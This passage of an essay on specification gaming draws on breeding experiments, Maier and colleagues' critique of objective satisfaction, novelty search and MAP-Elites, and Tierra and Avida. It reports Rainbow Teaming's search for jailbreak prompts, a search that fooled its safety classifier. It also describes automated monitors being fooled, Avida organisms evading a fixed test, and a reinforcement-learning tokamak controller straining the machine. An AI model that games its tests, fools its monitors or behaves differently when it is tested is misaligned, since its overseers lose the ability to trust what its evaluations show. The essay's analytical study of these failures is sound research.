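| Goal and error | Average goal as selection tightens | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
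| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Both power laws, independent, goal's tail heavier | Keeps rising, and the measure gets more accurate | None | None |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, power-law error concentrated where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

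These models select from a fixed pool of candidates, whereas an evolutionary algorithm breeds new candidates from the survivors. How an error in the measure affects later generations therefore depends on whether it is heritable. Luck in a noisy trial is drawn anew each generation, but an exploit is encoded in the genome, so descendants inherit it and can improve on it. The theorems therefore describe a single round of selection better than a whole run.

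### Selecting on one trait and changing another

Breeders have a theory for whole runs. They often select on one trait and watch another change, and they call the change a correlated response. Walsh derives the standard equation for it. If a breeder selects on trait *x*, the average of trait *y* changes per generation by

*CR*ᵧ = *i* × *h*ₓ × *h*ᵧ × *r* × *σ*ᵧ

Here *i* is the intensity of selection, which is how far the chosen parents are above the average of *x*, in standard deviations. *h*ₓ and *h*ᵧ are the square roots of the heritabilities of *x* and *y*, and *σ*ᵧ is the standard deviation of *y*. The genetic correlation, *r*, is positive if animals that inherit high values of *x* also tend to inherit high values of *y*. For present purposes, *x* is the specified objective and *y* is the intended one.

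Suppose a breeder keeps the top fifth of the animals, for which *i* is 1.4, and the heritabilities are 0.5 for *x* and 0.3 for *y*. With a genetic correlation of +0.5, *y* improves by 0.27 standard deviations per generation, and with a correlation of −0.5 it deteriorates by the same amount. Every other term in the equation is positive, so the genetic correlation alone determines whether *y* improves or deteriorates. Stronger selection only speeds up the change, and if selecting on the proxy does harm, the harm begins in the first generation.

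Breeders cannot determine this correlation just by measuring the animals' traits. Walsh stresses that the correlation visible in a population mixes inherited and environmental influences, and that the two can differ in sign. *Genetic analysis of digital image derived morphometric traits of black tiger shrimp* reports an observed correlation of +0.05 between body weight and condition factor, which is roughly weight in proportion to length, but a genetic correlation of −0.63. The genetic estimate predicts that selecting for weight will reduce the shrimp's condition, whereas the observed correlation suggests little change.

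### Muir's hens

The problem is harder when hens share cages, because one bird's genes affect another bird's record. A hen may survive and lay well partly because she bullies her cage mates. If a breeder who wants a productive flock chooses the hens with the best individual records, the next generation may contain more bullies.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which the animal scientist William Muir tried a different measure. He housed the daughters of each cock together in a cage and selected or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. For comparison, he kept an unselected line in cages of one bird each. Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among the hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from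 91 to 237 a year.

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival doubled from 169 to 348 days, while the rate of laying rose from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation.

Muir did not run a parallel line selecting the best individual layers, so his experiment cannot show that individual selection would have failed. His control hens also lived alone, which leaves open how much of the fall in deaths came from changes in conditions over the years. Craig and Muir (1996) addressed this last point in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, a companion paper on behaviour. They compared the selected line after seven generations with the unselected line and a commercial strain, housing hens of all three both singly and in cages of twelve, with their beaks intact. The selected hens had the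 best plumage in the shared cages, which suggests they pecked each other less.

The evidence against individual selection comes from elsewhere. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, review the theory and the experiments. They split each animal's genetic influence into a direct effect on its own record and a social effect on the record of each cage mate. In a cage of *n* birds, one bird's total contribution to the flock is

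direct effect + (*n* − 1) × social effect

If the cage mates are unrelated, selecting the best individuals lowers the average of the flock whenever

Var(direct) + (*n* − 1) × Cov(direct, social) < 0

For the condition to hold, the genes that help a bird must also harm its companions, and the combined harm must outweigh the benefit. This is more likely in larger groups if the harm to each companion stays the same, although Ellen and colleagues expect the effect on each companion to shrink as groups grow.

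They applied the theory to survival in two populations of hens, using estimates from earlier studies. For crossbred hens with unrelated cage mates, they predicted that individual selection would shorten survival by 8.1 days per generation and that group selection would lengthen it by 10.5. For purebred hens, they predicted that both methods would lengthen it by almost the same amount, 9.7 and 9.6 days. The same imperfect measure would do harm in one population and work well in the other because direct and social effects conflicted in the crossbred hens but not in the purebred ones. However, the purebred estimates were too uncertain to settle the sign of that relationship.

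*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reviews an experiment in which breeders selected two lines of Japanese quail for weight at six weeks under restricted feeding. In the first line they considered only each bird's direct effect, and in the second they also counted its effect on its companions. After 23 cycles of selection, birds in the second line were gaining about half a gram per hatch. The first line had gained no weight, and its deaths had increased by about a third of a bird per hatch.

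A later quail experiment, reported in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, used the same statistical method for all birds but housed some with relatives and others with strangers. Weight increased by 1.30 grams per round of selection among birds kept with relatives and by 0.13 grams among those kept with strangers. When a bird grows at the expense of its relatives, it lowers their records, which the method also uses to estimate its own merit. Housing relatives together therefore made the score reflect the social harm, without any change to the formula.

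These experiments partly fit the alarming claim. Selection on an incomplete measure can fail to advance the goal and also cause harm that nobody was measuring. But Muir also selected hard on an imperfect measure, the record of a cage, and got very nearly what he wanted.

### A gap under a good specification

The problems discussed so far come from a difference between the measure and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a gap would remain even if the designer specified exactly the right objective. The paper disputes what it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a system trained on an objective will end up satisfying it. It focuses on general-purpose AI, but its argument is meant to apply to any learning method.

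They divide the shortfall between the solution a search delivers and the best conceivable one into three parts, which are standard in learning theory:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because the search can only produce certain kinds of solution. Sims's creatures consisted of rigid blocks, so none of them could bend like an eel. Estimation error arises because the search scores candidates on a limited sample of situations. Ellefsen's networks, for example, saw food and poison in strict alternation and learned the order. Optimisation error arises because the search stops before finding the best available solution. Real systems have limited designs, data and time, so Maier and colleagues conclude that some shortfall is practically certain.

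The conclusion is sound, but falling short of an objective differs from gaming it. A search that runs out of time on a good objective usually produces a mediocre solution, such as a creature that walks slowly. Only estimation error creates a new proxy, because the search then optimises performance on the sample, and a candidate can do well on the sample without doing well in general.

Optimisation error can have the opposite effect to the one this view predicts. If Sims's falling towers won only because they were easier to evolve than good runners, a longer search would have improved the result. Stopping early can also help, because a search that stops short of the best score on its sample sometimes finds a solution that performs better everywhere else. The optimisation error is then negative, although Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as never negative.

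Maier and colleagues then add misspecification to their argument. They expect every written objective to differ from the intended one, because human aims are vague and depend on context. Relying on El-Mhamdi and Hoang and on Majka and El-Mhamdi, they call the strong form of Goodhart's law "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They reason that the error can grow along every dimension the objective leaves out, so it is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal. They recommend a limit on optimisation because nobody can calculate in advance where the decline will begin.

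The argument is weakest where it moves from a gap between the measure and the goal to a decline in the goal. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results on tails hold only for particular families of distributions, and that nobody can know the tail of the error because nobody can write down the goal. This makes it uncertain which form applies, but does not make the strong form the likely one. Their appeal to neglected dimensions has some force, since the quail that gained nothing while their companions died show how a search can exploit something the measure leaves out. But the appeal also has to assume that doing well on the measure uses up something the goal requires. Whether any measure could be safe from every such conflict is a separate mathematical question.

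Breeders have also long selected heavily on imperfect measures, and much of that selection has succeeded. Ellen and colleagues note that classical methods greatly improved growth in pigs and broiler chickens and egg numbers in laying hens, and had trouble mainly with traits that depend on how animals treat each other. This record would be hard to explain if strong selection on a proxy normally led to decline. Maier and colleagues could answer that breeders can replace a disappointing line of quail, whereas nobody could reverse the loss of control over AI that they fear. That is a good argument for caution, but it rests on the size of the possible loss, and the mathematics does not show that the loss is likely.

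The lens searches support the same conclusion. When the team capped the size of each part, an equally successful search produced no giant lens, so the 23-metre lens required rules without that cap as well as a strong search.

A designer can watch for a decline without knowing in advance where it would begin. Scoring a few candidates from each stage of a run with a better evaluator, such as Schoenauer and Sebag's slow wave simulation, would show whether performance on the goal is still rising with the score, has levelled off or has begun to fall. Researchers have since measured such curves in language models.

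## The view that fixed objectives are the mistake

A designer who checks a search against a better evaluator still assumes that the search should aim at a goal. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman (a co-author of both anecdote collections) reject that assumption for ambitious goals. They argue that scoring candidates by their closeness to a distant goal will usually mislead the search, however carefully the designer measures closeness.

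### Stepping stones

An evolutionary algorithm breeds from whatever scores well, so it works only if the ancestors of a good solution also score well. Stanley and Lehman call these ancestors stepping stones and argue that they often score badly. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, they must first push their fingers further in, which would lower a score based on how far out the fingers are.

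They expect the problem to get worse as goals become more ambitious. In a second paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they point out that humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors. Someone who bred flatworms for their resemblance to humans would have had almost nothing to select on.

Some of Lehman and Stanley's most direct evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where users evolve pictures. Mathematical functions generate the pictures, users choose the ones they like as parents for the next generation, and anyone can continue from a picture others have published. Users have arrived at recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. In most cases the picture's near ancestors did not look like the same object, and users had kept them because they liked something else about them. Users who set out to evolve a particular kind of image often failed. Lehman and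 Stanley also cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who set finished Picbreeder images as goals for the same algorithm and found that it could not effectively evolve them again.

That comparison favours the website somewhat. Its users succeeded if they came across any recognisable object, whereas the algorithm had the much narrower target of reproducing one particular picture. Still, a path to each picture plainly existed, and the algorithm did not find it by selecting for resemblance.

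In *Questioning Objectives*, the opening chapter of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) extend the claim to human achievement. They write that the stepping stones to great discoveries often "appear unrelated to the discoveries they actually enable". They think people and programs can explore intelligently without an objective, instead of wandering at random, and they intend their own algorithm to show how.

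### How novelty search works

Novelty search is evolutionary search that rewards behaviour unlike anything the search has produced before, rather than progress towards a goal. The designer first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these might be the coordinates of where it stops.

After each trial, the program compares the candidate's description with those of the current population and of an archive, which stores earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. It finds the *k* most similar ones and averages their distances:

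*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)]

Here *x* is the candidate, *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are its nearest neighbours, and *ρ* is its novelty score. If *k* is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2, while one that stops in an empty corner, 20, 25 and 30 units from its neighbours, scores 25. The second robot is more likely to have offspring. If its score exceeds a set threshold, it also enters the archive, so later robots that stop in the same corner score less. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm stays the same.

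Lehman and Stanley argue that rewarding new behaviour is better than trying everything because, although the number of possible genomes is practically unlimited, the number of distinct behaviours is much smaller. Countless genomes make a robot stop in the same place, for example. They also use a method called NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds parts, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones. A two-legged robot can score at first by falling over in a new way. Once the search has used up the easy ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

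Some critics object that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective, as the field uses the word, describes a region the search should reach, whereas novelty favours no region and changes as the search goes on. However, the program still has to check every candidate against the goal to determine when to stop.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot was steered by a neural network and had six sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacle and four for the rough direction of the goal. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the harder maze, the correct route passed through areas much further from the goal before reaching it.

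They ran NEAT with the same settings but three different ways of choosing parents. Goal-directed search scored each robot by how close to the goal it stopped, and novelty search scored it by how far it stopped from other robots' stopping points. A control assigned scores at random. A run succeeded if some robot stopped within five units of the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
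|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000. In the hard maze, scoring by distance to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. The methods differed only in the score, so the search algorithm cannot have caused the failure.

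The last row shows how much novelty search depended on the walls. With two of them removed, a robot could stop somewhere new just by driving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze.

Novelty search also depended on a well-chosen description of behaviour. *Quality Diversity* (2016) calls a robot's final position "highly aligned" with the goal in a maze, because a search that keeps finding new final positions will eventually find the exit. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The designer was still using knowledge of the task, but to choose the description instead of the score. The description did not have to be precise, however. Novelty search still solved the maze when the program could distinguish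 only 16 squares, although it took about three times as long.

Later experiments support the main result, though less dramatically. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), goal-directed search failed in all 50 runs on each of two difficult mazes, while novelty search solved the harder one in 14 runs. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared the methods on many mazes, and novelty search outperformed goal-directed search in 40% of them, mainly the more complex ones.

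Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes, with shortest routes of 10 to 100 steps, and ran each method ten times on each maze. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than goal-directed search. But every method got worse as the route got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few mazes with routes longer than 80 steps. They take this as tentative evidence that some specific goals can't be reached from a random start by any method. The experiment supports their pessimism about aiming at ambitious goals more than it supports the hope that novelty search will reach them.

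### Quality-diversity search

Novelty search has no objective, so it provides no way to select good robots over bad ones. Researchers soon wanted to select for performance again. Quality-diversity search is a compromise that keeps an archive of the best candidate found for each kind of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley developed an early version, in which candidates compete on performance only with others that behave similarly.

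The best-known version is MAP-Elites. As Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it, the user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. The program divides the range of each feature into intervals, which produces a grid of cells, one for each combination. It then proceeds as follows:

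1. It generates some random candidates, measures their performance and features, and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the best performer.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
3. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches the copy's features, which may be far from its parent's.
4. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the occupant, which it then discards.
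5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time or meets some other stopping rule.

A slow, heavy robot can survive in this archive even if every light robot is faster, and its descendants may later become the best light robots. The archive therefore preserves stepping stones to better designs. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

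Sims's falling creatures show how such an archive could limit gaming. If Sims had used MAP-Elites with height as a feature, a twenty-metre tower might have kept its own cell, but it could not have displaced the crawlers in the cell for one-metre creatures. At that height, toppling produces a speed of only 0.05 metres per second, which even a clumsy crawler could beat.

This protection works only if the exploit depends on a feature that the user has chosen. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues about Rainbow Teaming, which used MAP-Elites to find many different prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. Performance was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so strange that they confused the classifier as well, and it labelled harmless answers unsafe. As a result, the archive filled up with varied prompts that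 did not work. The team replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to fool.

### Deception and gaming

Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive if it points the search in the wrong direction. In their mazes, a robot with the highest possible score has reached the goal, as the designer wanted, but the scores along the way mislead the search. In metric gaming, by contrast, a system scores highly without achieving what the designer wanted.

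A small example shows that solving one problem can leave the other in place. Suppose an engineer wants a controller for a real robot in a real maze and evolves it in a simulator. The simulator has a bug that lets a robot pass through a wall if it hits one corner at full speed. The score is 200 minus the robot's distance from the goal, and the search could produce these four controllers:

| Controller | Where the robot stops | Score | Value to the engineer |
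|---|---|---|---|
| A | In a dead end, 20 units from the goal | 180 | None |
| B | Halfway along the correct route, 120 units from the goal | 80 | A stepping stone to C |
| C | At the goal, by the correct route | 200 | Works in the real maze |
| D | At the goal, through the wall | 200 | Fails in the real maze |

Goal-directed search prefers A to B and may never reach C, so the objective is deceptive. Novelty search can keep B because few robots have stopped there, and it can reach C from B. But C, which follows the route, and D, which exploits the bug, stop in the same place, so the program gives them the same description and accepts either as a solution. If the bug is easier to find than the route, the engineer gets D. Recording each robot's whole path would distinguish C from D, but novelty search would then reward D for its unusual path.

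Repairing the wall, by contrast, eliminates D, but A still scores higher than B, so goal-directed search stays stuck in the dead end.

Several of the earlier cases resemble controller D, including the absurd rock layouts and Sims's twitching swimmers. A search better at escaping dead ends would probably have found these solutions more reliably.

The two problems can also occur together. In another experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, with distance travelled in 15 seconds as the objective. A robot can gain some distance by falling forwards, and more than 40% of the goal-directed runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs, and its best robots travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for goal-directed search. A long fall games the metric and is also a dead end, because a robot that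 walks well scores higher. Sims's towers may have been dead ends of this kind. Novelty search is a plausible remedy for gaming in such cases, where the intended solution would score higher if the search could reach it.

### Whether better proxies are the answer

At the end of *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues revive the argument against objectives. They expect that any approximation of safe behaviour can be gamed, particularly if developers rely on automated monitors, which may game their own objectives or be fooled by the systems they watch. They compare the repeated search for a better proxy with Stanley and Lehman's argument, and suggest that finding one may not be enough. They also warn that even a carefully specified objective may hinder discoveries that nobody could have described in advance.

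The comparison conflates deception with gaming. When a monitor approves bad behaviour, a bad outcome receives a high score, whereas in the maze experiments the search never reaches a good outcome that would have scored higher. These experiments give little reason to think that dropping the objective would stop a system from fooling its monitor. They support the warning about discoveries more directly.

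Engineers can also reply that somebody has to decide whether a design works. A thousand novel ways of braking an aircraft are useless until someone finds out which ones stop it in time. Lehman and Stanley largely accept this. They do not claim that novelty search is better in general, and they note that it does not tend to refine a solution after finding it. They suggest using an ordinary objective-based search to tune its most promising results.

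Their position allows a test of success as long as the test does not steer the search. A requirement can reject two bad brakes without ranking them, so it gives no partial credit that could lead the search into a dead end or help an incomplete exploit spread. But a faulty test would still accept controller D, so the engineer has to get the test right under either approach.

One of the discoveries that Dharna and colleagues describe combined free exploration with a strict test. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optical experiments from standard laboratory parts, at first at random. It calculated exactly which quantum state each arrangement would produce and reported the arrangements that gave a particular form of entanglement, a quantum correlation between particles. It also added any arrangement that produced a non-trivial entangled state to its stock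 of parts, as a possible stepping stone, whether or not the arrangement had a foreseeable use. Krenn thought the available parts could produce entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but within a week the program found a way to produce ten. He and his supervisor spent several days working out how this was possible.

A test of this kind is hardest to write for an open-ended system, which is meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal. Stanley and Lehman's objection to objectives is strongest for such systems, but novelty is only a partial substitute for an objective. Lehman and Stanley concede that a novelty search left running after it had solved a maze would go on producing robots that stop in slightly different places, which observers would not find impressive. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) warn in *OMNI* that a search can game measures of novelty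 too.

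## The view that gaming exists only relative to someone's intention

A search that games a measure of novelty still produces things that are new by that measure. Someone objects to the results because they had hoped for something interesting. Some people think all gaming depends in this way on what somebody wanted, and that a search nobody set up could not game anything.

They start from the fact that selection depends only on scores. Dharna and colleagues write that optimisation "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". The maze robot that took the correct route and the one that went through the wall scored the same, and the first was better only because the engineer had plans for a real maze.

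Manheim and Garrabrant's notation can express this view if we add a subscript for the person whose goal it is. The score *M*(*s*) of a result *s* depends only on how the task is set up, but its value by the true goal, *G*(*s*), has to be its value to somebody. If *G*ₚ(*s*) is its value to a person *p*, the result games the metric relative to *p* when *M*(*s*) is high and *G*ₚ(*s*) is low. The same result can therefore game a metric relative to one person and not another. Natural evolution has no designer with a goal, so nothing in it games a metric in this strict sense.

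This view concerns what gaming is and leaves open what causes it. Someone can accept the view and still blame faulty specifications, or the strength of optimisation, for most of the cases people complain about.

### Selfish genes and digital parasites

Biology seems to offer counterexamples. When an animal carries one copy of a gene variant, that variant normally goes into half of its eggs or sperm. Some stretches of DNA, called selfish genetic elements, increase their own rate of transmission above this level, and they can spread even if they are useless or harmful to the animal.

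One of them, R2d2, is a region of mouse chromosome 2 that contains repeated copies of a gene. With seven or more copies it becomes selfish, and females with one such chromosome have passed it on to as many as 95% of their offspring. In one laboratory population its share rose from 50% to 85% in ten generations, and by the fifteenth it had completely replaced the alternative.

Such an element could spread even if it reduced its carriers' offspring by almost a third. If it is rare, each carrier has one copy, and if the population is stable, an average mouse leaves two surviving offspring. An ordinary variant then passes on 2 × 0.5 = 1 copy per carrier, so it neither spreads nor declines. If females pass the element to 95% of their offspring and males to the usual 50%, the average is 2 × 0.725 = 1.45 copies. If carrying it also reduces a mouse's offspring by a fraction *s*, the average becomes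 1.45 × (1 − *s*), which is above 1 as long as *s* is below about 0.31.

It is hard to find a metric that the genetic element R2d2 games. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, and R2d2 leaves more copies. Copying is not a proxy for some further success that the element lacks. From the mouse's side this still looks like cheating, and biologists call such elements outlaws and parasites.

A critic can reply that biology has standards that do not depend on intentions. A heart that stops pumping has failed, although nobody designed it, because hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Fair division might be the function of meiosis in the same sense, and R2d2 would then subvert that function. This is a reasonable looser use of "gaming". However, R2d2 also exists today because of what it does, so it has a function too, and nothing in biology ranks the function of meiosis above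 R2d2's. A breeder who had set up a colony to keep both variants in equal shares could supply that ranking, and would have good reason to say that R2d2 had ruined the plan.

Thomas Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a similar case in software. Ray seeded the memory of a virtual computer, Tierra, with a single 80-instruction program that copied itself. The copies competed for memory and processor time, and a routine called the reaper deleted the oldest and most error-prone ones when memory was 80% full. Ray wrote no fitness function because he thought that having one would leave organisms "not free to invent their own fitness functions".

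Parasites usually appeared early in a run. Each program marked its parts with short patterns made from two filler instructions, 0 and 1. The pattern 1100 marked the start of the copying routine and 1110 marked the end of the program, so a single mutation could turn the first into the second. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another but let them run one another's code, so the short offspring used a neighbour's copying routine. They could not reproduce alone, but they did well among the 80-instruction programs because a shorter program takes less work to copy.

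Later programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and loaded it with the hyper-parasite's location and length, so that from then on the processor copied the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. Programs then evolved that could reproduce only in groups, by passing control between neighbours. They were followed by 27-instruction "cheaters", which sat between the neighbours and intercepted control as it passed.

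The parasite can be described as cheating the host, or as being cheated by the hyper-parasite, but none of these programs has a point of view. The only person with a purpose was Ray, who wanted an evolving system that would become more diverse and complex, so the parasites were among his best results. An engineer who had used Tierra to evolve the shortest self-contained copying program would have called the same 45-instruction parasite an exploit.

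The argument would fail if evolution had purposes of its own, and researchers sometimes write as though it did. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution has "its own 'agenda' distinct from the programmer's", but their explanation doesn't depend on one. They describe how evolved computer programs fill up with junk code that can be deleted without any effect. Most random changes to a working program damage it, but a change to a program that is mostly junk will probably hit the junk, so its offspring tend to work as well as it did. Programs with intact offspring leave more descendants, which is enough to make programs grow longer until the search becomes very slow. Further improvement also gets harder because so few changes affect what a program does.

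### The filter in Avida

The organisms that evaded Charles Ofria's test for fast copying lived in Avida, a system in the same tradition as Tierra. Avida has no fitness function either, and an organism is fit if it replicates quickly. Experimenters still have some influence by presenting numbers to the organisms and speeding up those that process them in a desired way. In one experiment described in Discover magazine (2005), organisms evolved the ability to add.

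Ofria, who directed the Michigan State University laboratory that worked on Avida, wanted to know how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. Organisms that perform rewarded tasks run faster and so replicate faster, while those with robust genomes lose less to harmful mutations. To study robustness separately, Ofria tried to keep replication rates from improving. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation," Ofria told Discover.

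Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. An organism that makes no copies is no faster than its parent, so these organisms passed the test. In the population, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their parents.

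Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution that the organisms met in the population. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because organisms evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. Suppose a mutant performs a task with a probability of one half, and performing it doubles its speed. Half of such mutants skip the task during the test and pass, then average 1.5 times their parent's speed in the population. The test happens only once, when the mutation first appears, but the extra speed benefits every later generation.

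Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. As the experiment ran, the system deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This measured replication rates in the population itself, where he wanted them to stay constant.

Without the filter, nobody would have called a faster replicator a cheat. Ofria introduced an intended objective (no increase in replication rates in the population) and a proxy rule (no increase in the test). Avida still had no target for the organisms to evolve towards, but it now had a specification of what they must not become, and organisms could satisfy the rule in the test while replicating faster in the population.

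Ofria's intention had no effect on the organisms until he wrote a rule, and the rule made it advantageous to stop replicating in the test. His intention explains why this behaviour counts as gaming, but explaining why it evolved requires the rule and its fixed inputs.

Dharna and colleagues compare these organisms with a language model that remarked that someone seemed to be testing it, and they write of the organisms' "understanding of the test". But the organisms didn't need to understand the test, since any mutation that happened to halt copying on those particular inputs would have spread. A trained system whose learned goals differ from its training signal would be harder to describe, because it might have purposes of its own.

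### Exploits and inventions

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a surprising result is an exploit or an invention. If gaming is relative to intention, they should be able to make progress by asking who judged the result, by what standard, and whether that person could have written the standard down beforehand.

A fusion reactor gives a fairly clear example. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. A team that included Martin Riedmiller used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control these coils in a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, where physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers. The network impressed the physicists by holding the plasma stable for two seconds, but it did so partly with coils that served another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce,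 Riedmiller recalls that the physicists agreed it was a new control strategy and asked the team not to use it again because they were afraid something would break.

The physicists judged the controller by whether it was safe for their machine. They could have written this standard down, since they already knew that using those coils was a bad idea. The team later removed the coils from the network's control and retrained it successfully. The first controller is an odd case of gaming because it produced the stable plasma that the reward described but violated another requirement that nobody had mentioned.

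The next case received two verdicts from the same researchers. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave, from ten transistors and without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The circuits were physical ones, on a board with programmable switches. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so trial runs that rewarded only oscillation did not get started. Layzell therefore rewarded any output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the fitness function was

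*a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) × (*f*ₜ − |*f*ₜ − *f*|)

Here *a* is the average amplitude of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *f*ₜ is the target of 25 kHz. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness. The constant *k* converts frequency to volts, so the second term adds 3 volts for a steady signal at the target. A circuit at or below 60 Hz scored only *a*. All the measurements came from 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds.

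Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. If the formula counts amplitude in volts, amplitude added at most 0.05 to these circuits' scores, so their high scores must have come mainly from the frequency term. The circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Over such a short sample, the waves were steady enough to score well.

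These circuits failed as oscillators. Layzell could have excluded them with a longer sample or a minimum amplitude, but he would have needed a reason to think of it. Bird and Layzell were also interested in how new senses evolve, and for that purpose the circuits were a discovery. They argue that a simulation can't produce a truly new sensor, because the programmer has to decide in advance which features of the world can affect it. Their radio had developed a sensitivity that nobody had planned. They knew of only one earlier device that had done this, an "ear" that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew from metal threads in a chemical solution in the 1950s. In a later article, Bird and his co-authors recommend such systems to artists as interactive artworks.

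The successful oscillators met Layzell's aim, which was to show that evolution could produce an oscillator at a chosen frequency, but a manufacturer would have rejected them all. A few stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in a typical one with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%.

Mario Krenn's program, which found ten-dimensional entanglement, shows that a result can be unexpected without being gaming. Krenn had given it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, so he expected at most nine dimensions (3 × 3). The program exceeded nine by arranging the photons' paths so that either crystal could have produced all of them. Quantum mechanics then leaves both possibilities open at once, so the photons' origin adds to the entanglement. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues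 that the program "overcame the limit that I imposed", but that limit was his prediction. He had imposed only the list of parts, and the program's solution used only those parts.

In this case, Krenn had built the standard into the program beforehand. He and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, recognised in the solution a technique from a 1991 experiment by Leonard Mandel's group. Krenn had not known about it, and nobody had connected it with entanglement of this kind. He wanted complex entanglement and got more than he had thought possible. The tokamak physicists were also surprised by how well their controller worked, but it did something they did not want.

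### Elbow-walking and the disabled gripper

The hardest case to classify comes from Antoine Cully and colleagues, who wanted a six-legged robot that could recover from damage, such as a broken leg. They used MAP-Elites to evolve a large collection of gaits in simulation, so that the damaged robot could search for one that still worked. The algorithm sorted the gaits into cells by the percentage of time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell with 0% for all six feet would stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

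Lehman and colleagues list this among "legitimate solutions" that went beyond what experimenters expected. Dharna and colleagues cite it as an exploit, alongside a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips. They use it as evidence that different optimisation methods produce similar reward hacking.

Cully's team could have required the robot to stay upright, but had no reason to, because it thought the cell was impossible to fill. So it had no intention for or against walking on elbows. Its more general purpose was to give a damaged robot as many ways of moving as possible, and a gait that needs no feet plainly serves that purpose. Given that purpose, the earlier classification seems better. Someone who wanted the robot to carry a camera on its back would have reason to prefer the later classification.

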